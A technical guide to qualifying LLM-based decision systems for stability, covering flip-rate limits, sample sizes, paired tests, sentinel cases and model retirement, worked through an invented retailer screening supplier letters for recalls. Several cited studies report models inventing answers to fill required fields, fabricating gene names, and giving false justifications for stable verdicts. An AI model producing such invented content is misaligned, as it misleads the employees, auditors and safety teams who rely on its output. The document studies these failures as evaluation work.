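Fields with fixed options were the most vulnerable to unsupported answers. For support tickets with no transcript of the customer's call, GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment in all 20 trials. In the quotation field, which accepted any text, it wrote that no quote was available. A true/false field can't hold such a remark. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of models that interpret video, suggests, as a hypothesis, that yes-or-no questions discourage abstention because guessing seems to carry little penalty.

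Measuring only format validity can favour a model that invents answers over one that reports missing evidence. In all 40 trials about the posts, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required form and explained in prose that the evidence was missing. GPT-5.5 returned 40 valid forms with invented answers, and would rank above Claude Haiku 4.5 if the models were compared only by parser errors.

### Valid JSON without the required content

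Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarised the logs of industrial shifts. All of its summaries were valid JSON, but none complied with the data contract, the agreement about which information each output must contain. Each summary lacked content in at least one required section. A worker starting the next shift could have taken an empty task list to mean that there was nothing left to do.

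A stricter schema could have rejected the empty lists. But Usman's results suggest that a model forced to enter at least one task might invent one when there were none.

Microsoft instead checked whether the value of each output field already existed in the log. More than half did, so ordinary software now copies them, and the model only makes judgments such as how to classify an event. This raised compliance to 47% on 15 synthetic logs. All the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had recorded no system conditions. The software now adds an entry stating what it checked and that it found nothing, and after further fixes compliance reached 100%.

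The 100% compliance figure means that every section has content, not that the model classified the events correctly. Compliance also stayed at 100% when Microsoft switched to another model, but this doesn't show whether the two models made the same judgments. All the tests used synthetic logs.

### Repeatable selections that are wrong

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, measured repeatability, correctness, sensitivity to the prompt and validity separately. Three models received a table of gene statistics from lung cancer samples and had to select genes by statistical criteria. Each model ran every task ten times at temperature zero. The first four rows of the table give the overlap between two selections (genes in both divided by genes in either):

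| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs, top 20 of 127 borderline genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement with the reference, same task | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Agreement with the reference, selecting by a statistical cutoff | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Agreement between two prompts | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Invented gene names per run, separate ranking task | 0 | 0 | 20 |

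The cutoff task gives the clearest evidence of stable errors. Models had to select every gene whose adjusted p-value, a measure of statistical evidence, was above 0.05 and at most 0.10. A line of code could have found the 35 genes that met this condition. Riasat reports near-perfect repeatability across the tasks, yet no model's selection matched the reference. Gemini's scores imply that it returned about 125 genes, including all 35 correct ones.

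Choosing the top 20 is less clear-cut. GPT-5.2's score of 0.14 means its list shared five genes with the reference. The reference ranked genes only by adjusted p-value, but the models were also asked to consider effect size, so a model that followed the prompt could disagree with the reference. The two prompts in the fourth row also set different priorities, so Gemini's low score may partly be a correct response to a changed instruction. Riasat acknowledges this difference in emphasis.

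Claude's invented names looked like gene names, so a check for text strings would have accepted them. A schema that listed the 127 genes would have ruled them out, but Claude could still have chosen the wrong genes from the list.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A repeatable verdict can also come with explanations that change from run to run. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models judge whether 320 generated performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. Each judge answered the same yes-or-no questions 90 times per text at temperature zero and gave a justification each time. For both types of text, average agreement between repeated verdicts was above 99%.

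Software extracted the number, quotation or claim that each justification relied on, then grouped justifications that relied on nearly identical ones. The largest group contained 19% of the justifications for whether a review stayed within 200 words, but 99% of those for whether it used a required phrase.

A judge checking a 200-word limit might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next. Both counts are below the limit, so the verdict is "yes" both times. A counting error of the same size could flip the verdict on a text near the limit, where the decision margin is small.

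Shergadwala measured agreement between runs rather than correctness, so the study doesn't show how many of the stable verdicts were wrong. High agreement also doesn't show that the judges can detect a breach. On one question, verdicts agreed 99.8% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two runs, was only 0.523. Shergadwala considers the low kappa an artefact of how rarely the judges answered "no" and prefers another statistic, which gave 0.996. That choice is reasonable for measuring repeatability, but a judge that always answered "yes" would score just as well.

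Changing reasons are sometimes harmless. If a judge cites "transform" as an example of action-oriented language in one run and "lead" in another, both may be good evidence. The strict grouping may also have counted some rewordings as different reasons. But 185 and 192 cannot both be the correct word count of the same text, so at least one justification is false even if the verdict is right. A false justification matters to an employee who contests a review or an auditor who relies on the written record.

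Unstable reasons also raise doubt about whether the verdict depends on the evidence. A tester can check by adding 30 words to a 185-word text so that it exceeds the word limit, which should change the verdict to "no". If the verdict stays "yes", agreement across 90 runs is no reason to trust it. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for word limits and other rules that software can verify exactly, and keeping the model for questions such as tone.

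## Designing a qualification test for stability

A qualification test for stability starts with a written envelope, the range of conditions the test covers. Testers then count the flips, or changed decisions, and compare the counts with limits set in advance. The example here is an invented retailer that receives 40,000 letters a year from its suppliers. For each letter, a program retrieves three passages from the retailer's safety handbook and past correspondence, and a language model answers whether the letter reports a safety recall. The program sends each "yes" letter straight to the safety team and files the rest, so a missed recall can leave a dangerous product on the shelves.

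### Writing the envelope

The idea of qualifying a system for a stated range comes from older fields. In 2011 the US drug regulator, the FDA, defined process validation as gathering evidence that a process "is capable of consistently delivering quality product". Its three stages are designing the process, qualifying it and verifying it during production. According to BioProcess International's *Top 10 Changes in FDA's Process Validation Guidance*, the agency cares more about companies proving acceptable operating ranges than about their testing processes to failure. Developers of automated vehicles use a similar concept, the operational design domain, which specifies the roads, speeds and weather in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself.

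The retailer's envelope might look like this:

| Part | Inside the envelope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter types | emails and scanned letters from suppliers | notes of phone calls, messages from customers |
| Languages | English and German | all others |
| Length | up to 3,000 words | longer letters |
| Permitted changes | typing errors, paraphrase, new layout, an added marketing paragraph | edits that change what the supplier reports |
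| Corpus snapshots | the indexes of 1 October and 1 November | later indexes |
| Model | one pinned version | the alias |
| Settings | one prompt, temperature zero, three passages, a threshold of 0.5 | anything else |

Where possible, the retailer should choose boundaries that ordinary code can check. The program can measure a letter's length and detect its language, then pass any letter written in Polish to a person. It can't check whether a supplier's phrasing resembles those in the test.

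The retailer should test letters of many lengths, including those in the middle of the range. A drug mixture that is stable at 20 and 30 degrees is probably stable at 25, but a language model that makes stable decisions on short and long letters may still be unstable on those in between. In the experiment with random pseudo-words, knowing which questions were affected by ten irrelevant tokens barely helped predict which would be affected by 10,000.

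The test also needs a written rule for deciding whether a letter reports a recall. The rule should cover borderline cases, such as a supplier withdrawing a product because of a misprinted label, or asking shops to stop selling it until some checks are finished. Two members of the safety team label each test letter separately and settle their differences before they see any model output. If they cannot agree, the letter still counts towards the flip rate, but not towards accuracy or harmful flips.

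### Fixing the limits

The team next decides which results would be good enough. PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, written by inspectors and regulators, sets out rules for doing this with AI in medicines manufacturing. Under the draft wording that CIMCON Software reproduces, an expert in the process defines the acceptance criteria, and the company approves them before acceptance testing starts. The criteria may differ between subgroups, and the model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. This method is useful for the retailer to follow, but the draft gives its system no official backing. The draft ruled out language models in critical applications, a position that the European Medicines Agency was reassessing in mid-2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

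The retailer chooses four limits:

| Property | Limit |
|---|---|
| Format validity | under 1% of answers are invalid |
| Accuracy | at least as high as the clerks' accuracy, on recalls and on other letters separately |
| Flip rate | under 1% of letters in each comparison |
| Harmful flips on recalls | under 2% of the recalls that the system had identified |

The accuracy limit has two parts because only 2% of the letters report a recall, too few to affect overall accuracy much. Each limit should also apply separately, so that a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release system that combines several measures into one score but blocks any version that breaks a policy, however high its score. When Maiorano removed key safety instructions from a prompt for handling support tickets, the share of 60 tickets that complied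 with policy fell by over 90 percentage points on each of two datasets, and the system blocked the change. This shows that the system can catch a severe fault, which is much easier to detect than a change in 1% of verdicts.

### How many cases

Finding no flips in 50 letters is weak evidence, because a system that flips on 1% of letters would produce that result 61% of the time. If the true flip rate is p, the probability of at most k flips in n randomly chosen letters is

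Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i letters from n. To show with 95% confidence that under 1% of letters flip, n must be large enough for this probability to be at most 5% when p is 1%. The last two columns of the table give the chance that a better system passes.

| Letters | Most flips allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
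|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% | over 99% |

A system that flips twice in 600 letters therefore fails, even though its observed rate is 0.33%. A system with a true rate of 1% would have two or fewer flips 6.1% of the time, and the 95% upper limit on the flip rate is 1.05%. The smallest test is also the most likely to reject good systems, and it rejects one with a true rate of 0.1% about a quarter of the time. The retailer chooses to test 1,000 letters and allow four flips. For the recalls, the same formula with a limit of 2% allows no harmful flips in 149 letters, one in 236 or two in 313, and the retailer chooses 313.

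The unit in these calculations is the letter, not the call to the model. Running 30 letters ten times each takes 300 calls, but if no letter flips, the test has shown only that fewer than 9.5% of letters do. Repeating a clear case ten times provides almost no information about the next letter. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reports that on a multiple-choice benchmark, a plan that ran every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the same number of calls first for more questions and then for more prompt wordings.

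When a test includes several runs per letter, the tester can calculate a confidence interval with a bootstrap that resamples whole letters. Each resample draws 1,000 letters at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each letter together. Ning and Li resampled whole questions this way 50,000 times in their audit of document collections.

### Choosing the letters

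A random sample of 1,000 letters represents the retailer's ordinary mail, but it contains only about 20 recalls, the letters that matter most. Suppose a new wording changes the verdict on five letters, all of them recalls. The flip rate is 0.5% overall but 25% among recalls. With so few recalls, the 95% confidence interval for their flip rate runs from 11% to 47%.

*Accelerating Discovery* (2025) describes a tool that screens sources for literature reviews. Its developers checked it on 368 of 8,482 candidates, a sample size calculated for a margin of error of five percentage points. The tool voted "yes" on only 11 sources. Its reported agreement with human reviewers was 96%. If that figure covers all the votes, about 15 of them disagreed with the reviewers, which is more than the total number of "yes" votes.

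The retailer would have to draw around 15,650 random letters to find 313 recalls, so it takes the recalls from its archive instead. It uses one letter per recall, because 40 copies of the same notice are one case. But the archive holds only the recalls that somebody noticed at the time, and the ones everybody missed may also be the hardest for the model.

The retailer also adds 200 borderline letters that report no recall. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for people who use language models as judges, includes a question about whether the test set has hard cases. The retailer should run the model on a separate batch of letters and select those with small margins or disagreement between runs, rather than those that look ambiguous. The selection is valid only for the model used to make it.

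Extra borderline letters raise the flip rate of the whole set, so the retailer has to weight each group by its share of the ordinary mail. Leaving the archived recalls aside, suppose the results are:

| Group | Share of ordinary mail | Letters tested | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 5% | 250 | 15 | 6.0% |
| Other | 95% | 950 | 2 | 0.2% |

The unweighted rate is 17 out of 1,200, or 1.4%. The weighted rate is 0.05 × 6.0% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.5%. The extra letters reduce the estimate's standard error from about 0.22 percentage points with the 1,000 random letters alone to about 0.16. The table of allowed flips applies only to a simple random sample, so the retailer uses the 1,000 random letters to decide whether the system passes, and the weighted rate as a more precise estimate.

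Yorke (2026) weighted a sample for the same reason in *Beyond accuracy*. She had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics, using eight different set-ups. Some topics made up less than 1% of the full 9,061 questions, so she sampled up to 60 from each topic and weighted the topics by their true shares.

Weighting cannot make up for letters that the archive lacks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish a model's accuracy on the test questions from its accuracy on the wider population they represent. The retailer wants to know the accuracy on the wider population, and a sample of last year's mail can be used to estimate it only if next year's mail is similar.

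### Running the comparisons

The first step is to measure the noise floor by running every letter again with nothing changed. If it is 2%, no perturbation is likely to meet a limit of 1%, and the retailer has to reduce the noise first or raise the limit. The 1% limit applies to the raw flip rate because the safety team has to deal with flips from both noise and wording. Subtracting the noise floor, as in the comparison of document collections, helps to find the cause of the flips but requires repeated runs. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of sensitivity to prompts, used a single run for each question and variant, so its estimate of the prompts' effect is an upper bound that may include noise.

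The retailer then applies the permitted changes one at a time and counts the flips for each change separately. It should not classify a letter as unstable just because one of its variants gets a different verdict. With ten variants that each differ from the baseline 1% of the time at random, 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of letters would look unstable. Yorke's results show this effect. Each alternative set-up disagreed with her main one on 5.0% to 11.6% of questions, but 24.3% of questions got more than one label across all eight set-ups. In five unchanged runs of the main set-up, pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78% of questions on average, but 5.42% of questions changed label at least once.

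Testing each change separately shows which ones alter the verdict, and testing them together shows whether small effects add up. Suppose a letter has a margin of m = 1.0. A paraphrase that lowers the margin by 0.6 leaves the verdict at "yes", and so does a new index that lowers it by 0.6. Together they lower the margin to −0.2 and change the verdict to "no".

However, a combined rewrite is not always the harshest test. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports how often models committed a violation in one scenario under nine kinds of irrelevant change, with 300 runs per variant. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate ranged from 0% under some company names to 88.7% under others. For DeepSeek V3.1, the rate varied by about 49.5 percentage points when only the wording changed, as much as it did under full rewrites. A tester who used only full rewrites might never have tried the company names.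 Because they come from a single scenario, these results provide little evidence of how common such extremes are.

To compare snapshots, the retailer keeps the letters and the model fixed and changes only the index. Before calling the model, it can count how often a search of the new index still finds the passages each letter needs. Irankhah and Arif (2026) made this check in *RAGFlip* when they replaced BM25 with newer search models. On HotpotQA, where a question may need several passages, the BGE search model lost 2.2% of the questions that BM25 had handled when one relevant passage was enough, and 13.7% when the search had to find every relevant passage. If judging a recall letter requires both the handbook's definition and an exception to it, the retailer should count the search as successful only if it finds both.

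To compare model versions, the retailer runs both on the same letters in the same period, alternating between them. Yorke repeated her main set-up about five months after the other runs, through a model alias, so she cannot separate the effect of the set-up from changes over time. She also lost the raw outputs when the cloud environment that stored them was deleted, and could analyse only eight of the original 17 set-ups. The retailer should keep every prompt, set of passages and raw answer, including failed calls and invalid answers, outside the environment where it runs the test. Ning and Li warn that rerunning only the calls that gave unwelcome answers would invalidate the noise baseline.

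Testing every combination soon requires a large number of calls. With six versions of each letter (the original, four with a single edit and one with all the edits), two indexes, two model versions and three runs, each letter needs 72 calls, and the random sample needs 72,000. Messing recommends a small pilot with all combinations to find out which factors matter, followed by a larger test of those factors. A pilot with 50 letters would take 3,600 calls.

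In Messing's data on whether chatbot answers were safe, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single prompt and judge. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the single-prompt, single-judge cost. These figures are for an average, in which random changes in individual cases cancel out. The retailer cares about individual letters, so the pilot should also count flips.

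No published study appears to cross changes in inputs, document collections and model versions. Messing crosses questions, prompts, temperatures, models and repeated runs, but not document collections. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested several prompts and temperatures on an old and a new version of a Mistral model that scored proposals. With the original prompt, the new version gave 93.3% of the proposals the same score. The problem persisted at three temperatures, but a reworded prompt partly restored the differences between proposals. The old version was not sensitive to the prompt in this way. Testing the new version with only the reworded prompt could have missed most of the fault. Combined tests are worth including because of such interactions, but there is no evidence yet on how often they occur when inputs, document collections and model versions all change.

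### Judging the results

Suppose the first seven rows below come from the current model, and the last row comes from the provider's next version, tested with the original letters and the October index.

| Compared with the baseline | Flips in 1,000 random letters (at most 4) | Harmful flips in 313 recalls (at most 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input again | 1 | 0 | passes |
| Typing errors | 2 | 0 | passes |
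| Paraphrase | 4 | 2 | passes |
| New layout | 1 | 0 | passes |
| Added marketing paragraph | 3 | 4 | fails |
| November index | 3 | 1 | passes |
| All edits and the November index | 9 | 5 | fails |
| Next model version | 22 | 2 | fails |

Adding the marketing paragraph passes the test on ordinary mail but fails it on recalls. A test without the extra recalls would probably have missed this failure. The retailer could have its program cut such paragraphs before the model reads the letter. The retailer would then have to repeat the test with new letters, because a fix designed around the old ones may work only on those.

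Deleting the failed rows and claiming stability for the others would raise the chance of a false pass. If the retailer decided beforehand that every row must pass, a system that breaks at least one limit has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. If the retailer instead keeps whichever rows pass, each row is a separate chance to accept a bad condition by luck. With eight conditions just at the limit and independent results, at least one would falsely pass up to 34% of the time. In their main study, Ning and Li specified in advance three conditions that all had to hold, and no secondary result could make up for a failed condition.

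Requiring every row to pass makes a system more likely to fail the test. A system with a true flip rate of 0.3% passes one comparison with 1,000 letters 82% of the time, but it passes all eight of a set of independent comparisons only about 20% of the time. The rows share the same letters, so their results are not really independent, but a retailer with a long list of comparisons will still need a larger sample.

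In the last row, suppose that 12 of the 22 flips went from right to wrong (b) and 10 from wrong to right (c). The usual test for paired verdicts, McNemar's test, compares b with c. Its common form is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

which is 0.18 here, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The exact version, which treats each flip as a toss of a fair coin, gives a p-value of 0.83. McNemar's test is the right way to find out whether accuracy has changed, but it cannot detect flips that balance, such as the online shop's 40 in each direction. Yorke ran exact McNemar tests on all 28 pairs of her set-ups and found no significant difference in accuracy after correcting for the number of tests. Yet 17.9% of the questions had the same label as the human coding under some set-ups and a different one under others.

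A non-significant result also doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same, because a small test finds few differences of any kind. The retailer should instead calculate how large a fall the data can rule out. The standard error of the change in accuracy is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which follows from the formula that Irankhah and Arif use for the net gain of a new search model. With the retailer's numbers, the change is −0.2 percentage points and the standard error 0.47. The 95% lower limit is −0.97, so the data just rule out a fall of one point. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score essays, applied this logic by fixing in advance how small a difference between two versions had to be for them to count as equivalent.

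The next version therefore has nearly the same accuracy as the current one and still fails, because it changes 2.2% of the verdicts.

### Referring uncertain letters to a person

The retailer could still adopt the new version if it sent uncertain letters to the safety team. For example, it could refer every letter with P(yes) between 0.1 and 0.9, which means a decision margin below 2.2. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 letters fall in this range under at least one of the two versions, and that these include 18 of the 22 flips. The other 940 letters then contain four flips, which is within the limit because four flips are acceptable in a sample of at least 913 letters.

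Referring letters reduces coverage, the share of letters that the system decides by itself, from 100% to 94%. At five minutes each, the 2,400 letters referred each year take 200 hours. The retailer has to choose the range before the test, using letters that are not in the test. Otherwise it could keep widening the range until no flips remained. It also has to count three outcomes ("yes", "no" and "referred"), since a new version that referred 20% of the letters would flip very few verdicts but overwhelm the safety team.

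If the model returns no probabilities, the program can run each letter three times and refer it when the answers differ. This triples the cost and misses many unstable letters. If a letter gets "yes" on 90% of runs, the three answers will differ only 27% of the time, and on a deterministic server they will never differ.

The same referral rule can give very different results after a small change in set-up. Yorke tested eight set-ups with one rule, which referred any question with a score below 0.99, and the share of questions referred ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. In her main set-up, the rule referred 36.0% of the questions, and accuracy was 83.6% on the rest, compared with 69.6% on all questions. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule referred only 0.9% and hardly affected accuracy. Her program may have read the score at a token before the final answer, so this result isn't evidence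 that reasoning makes models overconfident. Even so, the difference shows that the envelope should include the method of calculating the score as well as the threshold.

Low confidence is also an imperfect guide to which verdicts a new version will get wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared several warning signs on updates of open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, the closest task to yes-or-no decisions. On harder mathematics and on programming, measures of how much the two versions' probabilities differed more often added useful information. No measure was best for every update. Sheng and Lu also suggest sending risky cases back to the old model rather than to a person, which works only while the provider still offers that model.

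Referral cannot catch errors on which all the runs agree. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions that had the same label in all eight set-ups, the accuracy of her main set-up rose from 69.6% to 79.0%. On the other 21% of the 908, all eight set-ups agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label. The human coding may be wrong in some of these cases, but no rule based on disagreement between set-ups would have referred any of them. Since accuracy rose only because questions were removed, a report of accuracy after referral should always state the coverage.

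People's judgments vary too. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians' treatment recommendations changed about 20% more than models' did when AI-generated conversations and summaries replaced ordinary case descriptions. The retailer should give its safety team the original letter and the written rule, and occasionally have two people judge the same letter independently.

### Arbitrary limits, unexpected letters and stable errors

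No statistical principle makes 1% the right flip rate, and official rules mostly leave the choice open. Yorke analysed 37 British and EU documents on AI assurance. The provisions she cites from the EU's AI Act require predefined metrics and thresholds for high-risk systems but do not prescribe a common measure of agreement between repeated runs. A British testing framework gives the example of requiring reviewers to find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable, a threshold that would be far too low for recalls.

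The retailer can make its limits less arbitrary by calculating how many missed recalls they would allow. It receives about 800 recall letters a year. If every letter arrived with a change that caused harmful flips at the 2% limit, the system would miss up to 16 recalls it would otherwise have caught. The safety team may decide that this is too many. A limit of 0.5% would then require testing 598 recalls with no harmful flips. Setting the limit in advance doesn't make it correct, but it prevents anyone from choosing it to fit the result. The report should also give the number of harmful flips and the upper limit next to "pass", since a system could pass with two harmful flips or with none.

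Some real letters will also fall outside the range the test covers, and here the comparison with drug manufacturing is weak. A manufacturer can reject raw materials that don't meet its specification, but the retailer cannot control how suppliers write. Its program can send to a person any letter that is too long or in the wrong language, but it will not recognise every new way of announcing a recall. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) say in *Noise-Response Calibration* that a pass on their test for model judges holds only for the kinds of noise tested. Reporting the share of mail that falls outside the measurable limits would at least show how much of the work the retailer's claim does not cover.

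The most serious objection is that rewarding stability can entrench errors. A model that ignored the letter would pass every flip test. The accuracy limits exclude the extreme cases, and the retailer can also add edits that should reverse the verdict, such as changing "we are recalling batch 4417 because the charger overheats" to "we have tested batch 4417 and no recall is necessary". If the model responds correctly to all 59 edits of this kind, the retailer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 5% of such edits in general.

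Khomiakov and Frellsen turn this idea into an acceptance rule. They add more and more noise to the input and accept a model as a judge only if its accuracy falls as expected. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell significantly on all four sets of texts, but on only 49 of 138 classification tasks based on tables of numbers. Its accuracy before any noise was added also tended to be lower on the tables where noise made no difference. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that the model may rely on shortcuts or memorised data for these tables. Part of the pattern may also arise simply because a model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose.

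A limit on all flips can also block improvements. If a new version corrected 30 errors in 1,000 letters and introduced none, it would fail the retailer's 1% limit. The retailer could instead have people review the changed verdicts when flips exceed that limit, and reject a version automatically only for harmful flips. Limiting harmful flips can still reduce the overall improvement, as Irankhah and Arif found on 3,452 search queries. Replacing BM25 with BGE raised the number of queries with a relevant passage in the top ten from 1,600 to 2,777, but 97 queries that had one lost it. Merging the two rankings reduced those losses to 23, but also reduced the net gain from 1,177 queries to 873.

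## Keeping a qualification valid after changes

The retailer's test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, index and settings. The retailer will change some of these parts to improve the system, and suppliers will alter or withdraw others. The retailer has to notice each change, decide how much of the test to repeat, and have a fallback in case the new combination fails.

### Aliases, pinned versions and self-hosted models

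How much can change without the retailer's consent depends on how it obtains the model:

| | Alias | Pinned version | Self-hosted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | only the name | the model, according to the provider | the weights, the server software and the hardware |
| What can still change | everything behind the name | servers, filters and the date on which access ends | whatever the operator updates or has to replace |
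| Main cost | changes take effect before anyone tests them | a new qualification before each retirement date | hardware, staff and a narrower choice of models |

OpenAI expects to keep regularly updating the model behind its alias "chat-latest" and recommends other models for production use. That recommendation has changed too, from GPT-5.5 in June to GPT-5.6 Sol in August and the GPT-6 family in October. An alias also makes it difficult to compare the old and new models fairly, because the operator may be unable to call the old one once the alias points to the new one.

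Pinning a model version keeps the model from changing for as long as the provider offers that version. According to Anthropic's documentation, a model identifier with a snapshot date always refers to the same model, on every platform. This guarantee does not cover the servers that run the model. In 2025, server faults altered Claude's answers while the model's name stayed the same.

A company that downloads an open model can keep the weights indefinitely and install batch-invariant kernels. It still has to apply security updates and eventually replace its hardware, but it can choose when to make these changes and test them first. The retailer receives about 110 letters a day, so its own server would be idle most of the time. Self-hosting makes more sense for a company that makes many more decisions or must be able to reproduce old verdicts years later.

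### Retirement dates

A customer who never uses an alias still has to requalify when the provider withdraws the pinned model. On 18 September 2026, Google (2026) restricted access to its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, but told them that the models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 45 days later, on 2 November. From 1 December it routed requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and requests for 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the name "gemini-2.5-pro" in effect became an alias.

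The replacements also lack the sampling settings of the old models. If the retailer had qualified Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature zero, it could not have repeated the test on the replacement at that setting.

Choosing a newer model would not have given the retailer more time:

| Model | General release | Google routes requests to another model | Notice in the release notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | from 1 December 2026 | 29 days |
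| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | by 8 October 2026 | none |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | by 8 October 2026 | none |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | from 15 December 2026 | 14 days |

Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, although it had advertised an introductory price for the model until the end of the year. Other providers and products can have longer schedules. For example, OpenAI gave users of four transcription models six months' notice in August 2026.

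A request to a retired model may also return an error instead of another model's answer. Google Cloud, which sells the same models through a separate service, warns that such requests typically get a 404 error. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, users of Google's developer service reported these errors before the October date they had planned for, and one wrote that their application was completely offline. Rerouting avoids such outages, but an error is safer for the retailer because its program can send the letter to a person, whereas a rerouted request returns a normal-looking verdict from a model nobody has tested.

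A model's retirement date can depend on where the customer buys access. A user in another thread, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, found that one Google service listed no shutdown date for that model while the other listed 20 October 2026.

Providers also withdraw parts of a system other than the language model. In January 2026 Google shut down text-embedding-004, a model that converts text into vectors for search, six weeks after announcing the date. Vectors from different models are generally not comparable, so a company using it would have had to rebuild its index. In June, OpenAI announced that it would retire its evaluation platform and its feature for storing reusable prompts. The retailer should therefore keep its test cases, prompts and results in its own files.

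### Noticing a change

To find out why a verdict changed, the retailer needs a record of how the system produced each verdict. The record should include the model name in the request, any model name in the response, the time, the full prompt with the retrieved passages, the index snapshot, and settings such as reasoning effort and service tier. It should also include the raw output and the score, because the parsed verdict alone would not show a drop in score from 0.91 to 0.55.

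The retailer needs sentinel cases to check whether a model still gives the same verdict on the same letter, which records of live decisions cannot show. Sentinel cases are a fixed set of letters that the retailer regularly runs through the model, comparing the new verdicts with the usual ones. The set should include both clear and borderline cases because they reveal different faults.

Suppose the retailer runs 40 borderline letters every day, and the model departs from its usual verdict on each letter 10% of the time. About four departures a day are then normal. If the retailer investigates whenever there are ten or more in a day, chance alone will cause about two investigations a year. If a model change raises the departure rate to 30%, the count will reach ten on about 80% of days.

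A fault that reverses 1% of all answers at random barely changes the count for borderline letters, so they are less useful for detecting it. If the retailer ran 60 clear letters that had never changed verdict, it would see at least one reversal on 45% of days and almost certainly one within a week. A fault that always affects the same few letters is harder to find, because rerunning the same sentinels adds no information about the other letters.

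The retailer can run each sentinel once with stored passages and once with a fresh search to separate the effect of the index from that of the model, prompt and settings.

A sentinel set cannot estimate the flip rate for ordinary mail, because it contains far too many borderline letters. Different models have different borderline cases, so each newly qualified model needs a new selection of borderline letters, but the clear letters can stay.

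### Releasing a change

Before adopting a new version, the retailer can run it alongside the old one on incoming mail while only the old version routes letters. At 110 letters a day, collecting 1,000 letters takes nine days, but collecting 313 recalls takes 20 weeks. About 64 recalls would have arrived in the 29 days between Google's announcement and the rerouting of Gemini 2.5. Even if none had flipped, the retailer could only have concluded, with 95% confidence, that the rate of harmful flips was below 4.6%, but its limit is 2%. It therefore needs a labelled archive of recalls before any notice arrives.

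Most of the cost of testing comes from labelling letters and reviewing the verdicts that changed, because the model calls are cheap. Testing 1,313 letters under the original condition and eight other conditions takes 11,817 calls. If each prompt has 2,000 tokens, the input costs $2.36 with GPT-6 Luna and about $95 with Gemini 4 Carbon at its December price of $4 per million tokens. Output tokens cost extra, especially if the model reasons before answering.

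A release gate is a check that keeps a new version out of use unless its results meet the limits. The retailer should compare each new version with the last one and with the version it originally qualified. Twelve monthly updates that each flip the verdicts on 0.9% of letters would all pass a 1% limit on changes from the previous version, yet together they could change up to 10.8% of verdicts. The total may be much smaller, because some verdicts change back.

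Besides the gate, the retailer needs a way to revert changes. Reverting a prompt is easy if the retailer kept the old one, but reverting a model is possible only while the provider still offers the old version. Reverting only one part can also produce a combination that nobody has tested, such as the October model with the December index. The retailer should therefore restore the whole qualified combination or use a second model that it has already qualified. If neither is available, staff can read the letters. At five minutes each, 110 letters a day would take about nine hours, which the safety team could manage for a few weeks.

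Not every change justifies a full test. The table gives a reasonable minimum for the retailer:

| Change | Retest before release |
|---|---|
| New decision threshold | recalculate verdicts from stored scores, then check flips and accuracy; no model calls needed |
| New prompt, answer labels or output format | all comparisons on random letters and recalls |
| Documents added to the index | repeat every search; rerun the letters whose passages or passage order changed |
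| New embedding model, chunking or reranker | check that searches still find the necessary passages, then rerun all letters |
| New temperature, reasoning effort or service tier | measure the noise floor again, then all comparisons |
| Same weights on new hardware or server software | repeated runs and sentinels; all comparisons if either exceeds its limit |
| New model version, or an alias that has moved | all comparisons, and a new set of borderline letters |
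| New language, letter type or supplier group | newly labelled letters from that group |
| New rule for what counts as a recall | relabel the letters and test accuracy; some flips are now correct |
| Sentinel alarm with no known cause | refer uncertain letters to staff and run all comparisons |

If added documents change the passages for 60 of the 1,000 random letters, the retailer needs to rerun only those 60, provided the model and settings are the same. It must still divide the flips by 1,000 to get the flip rate.

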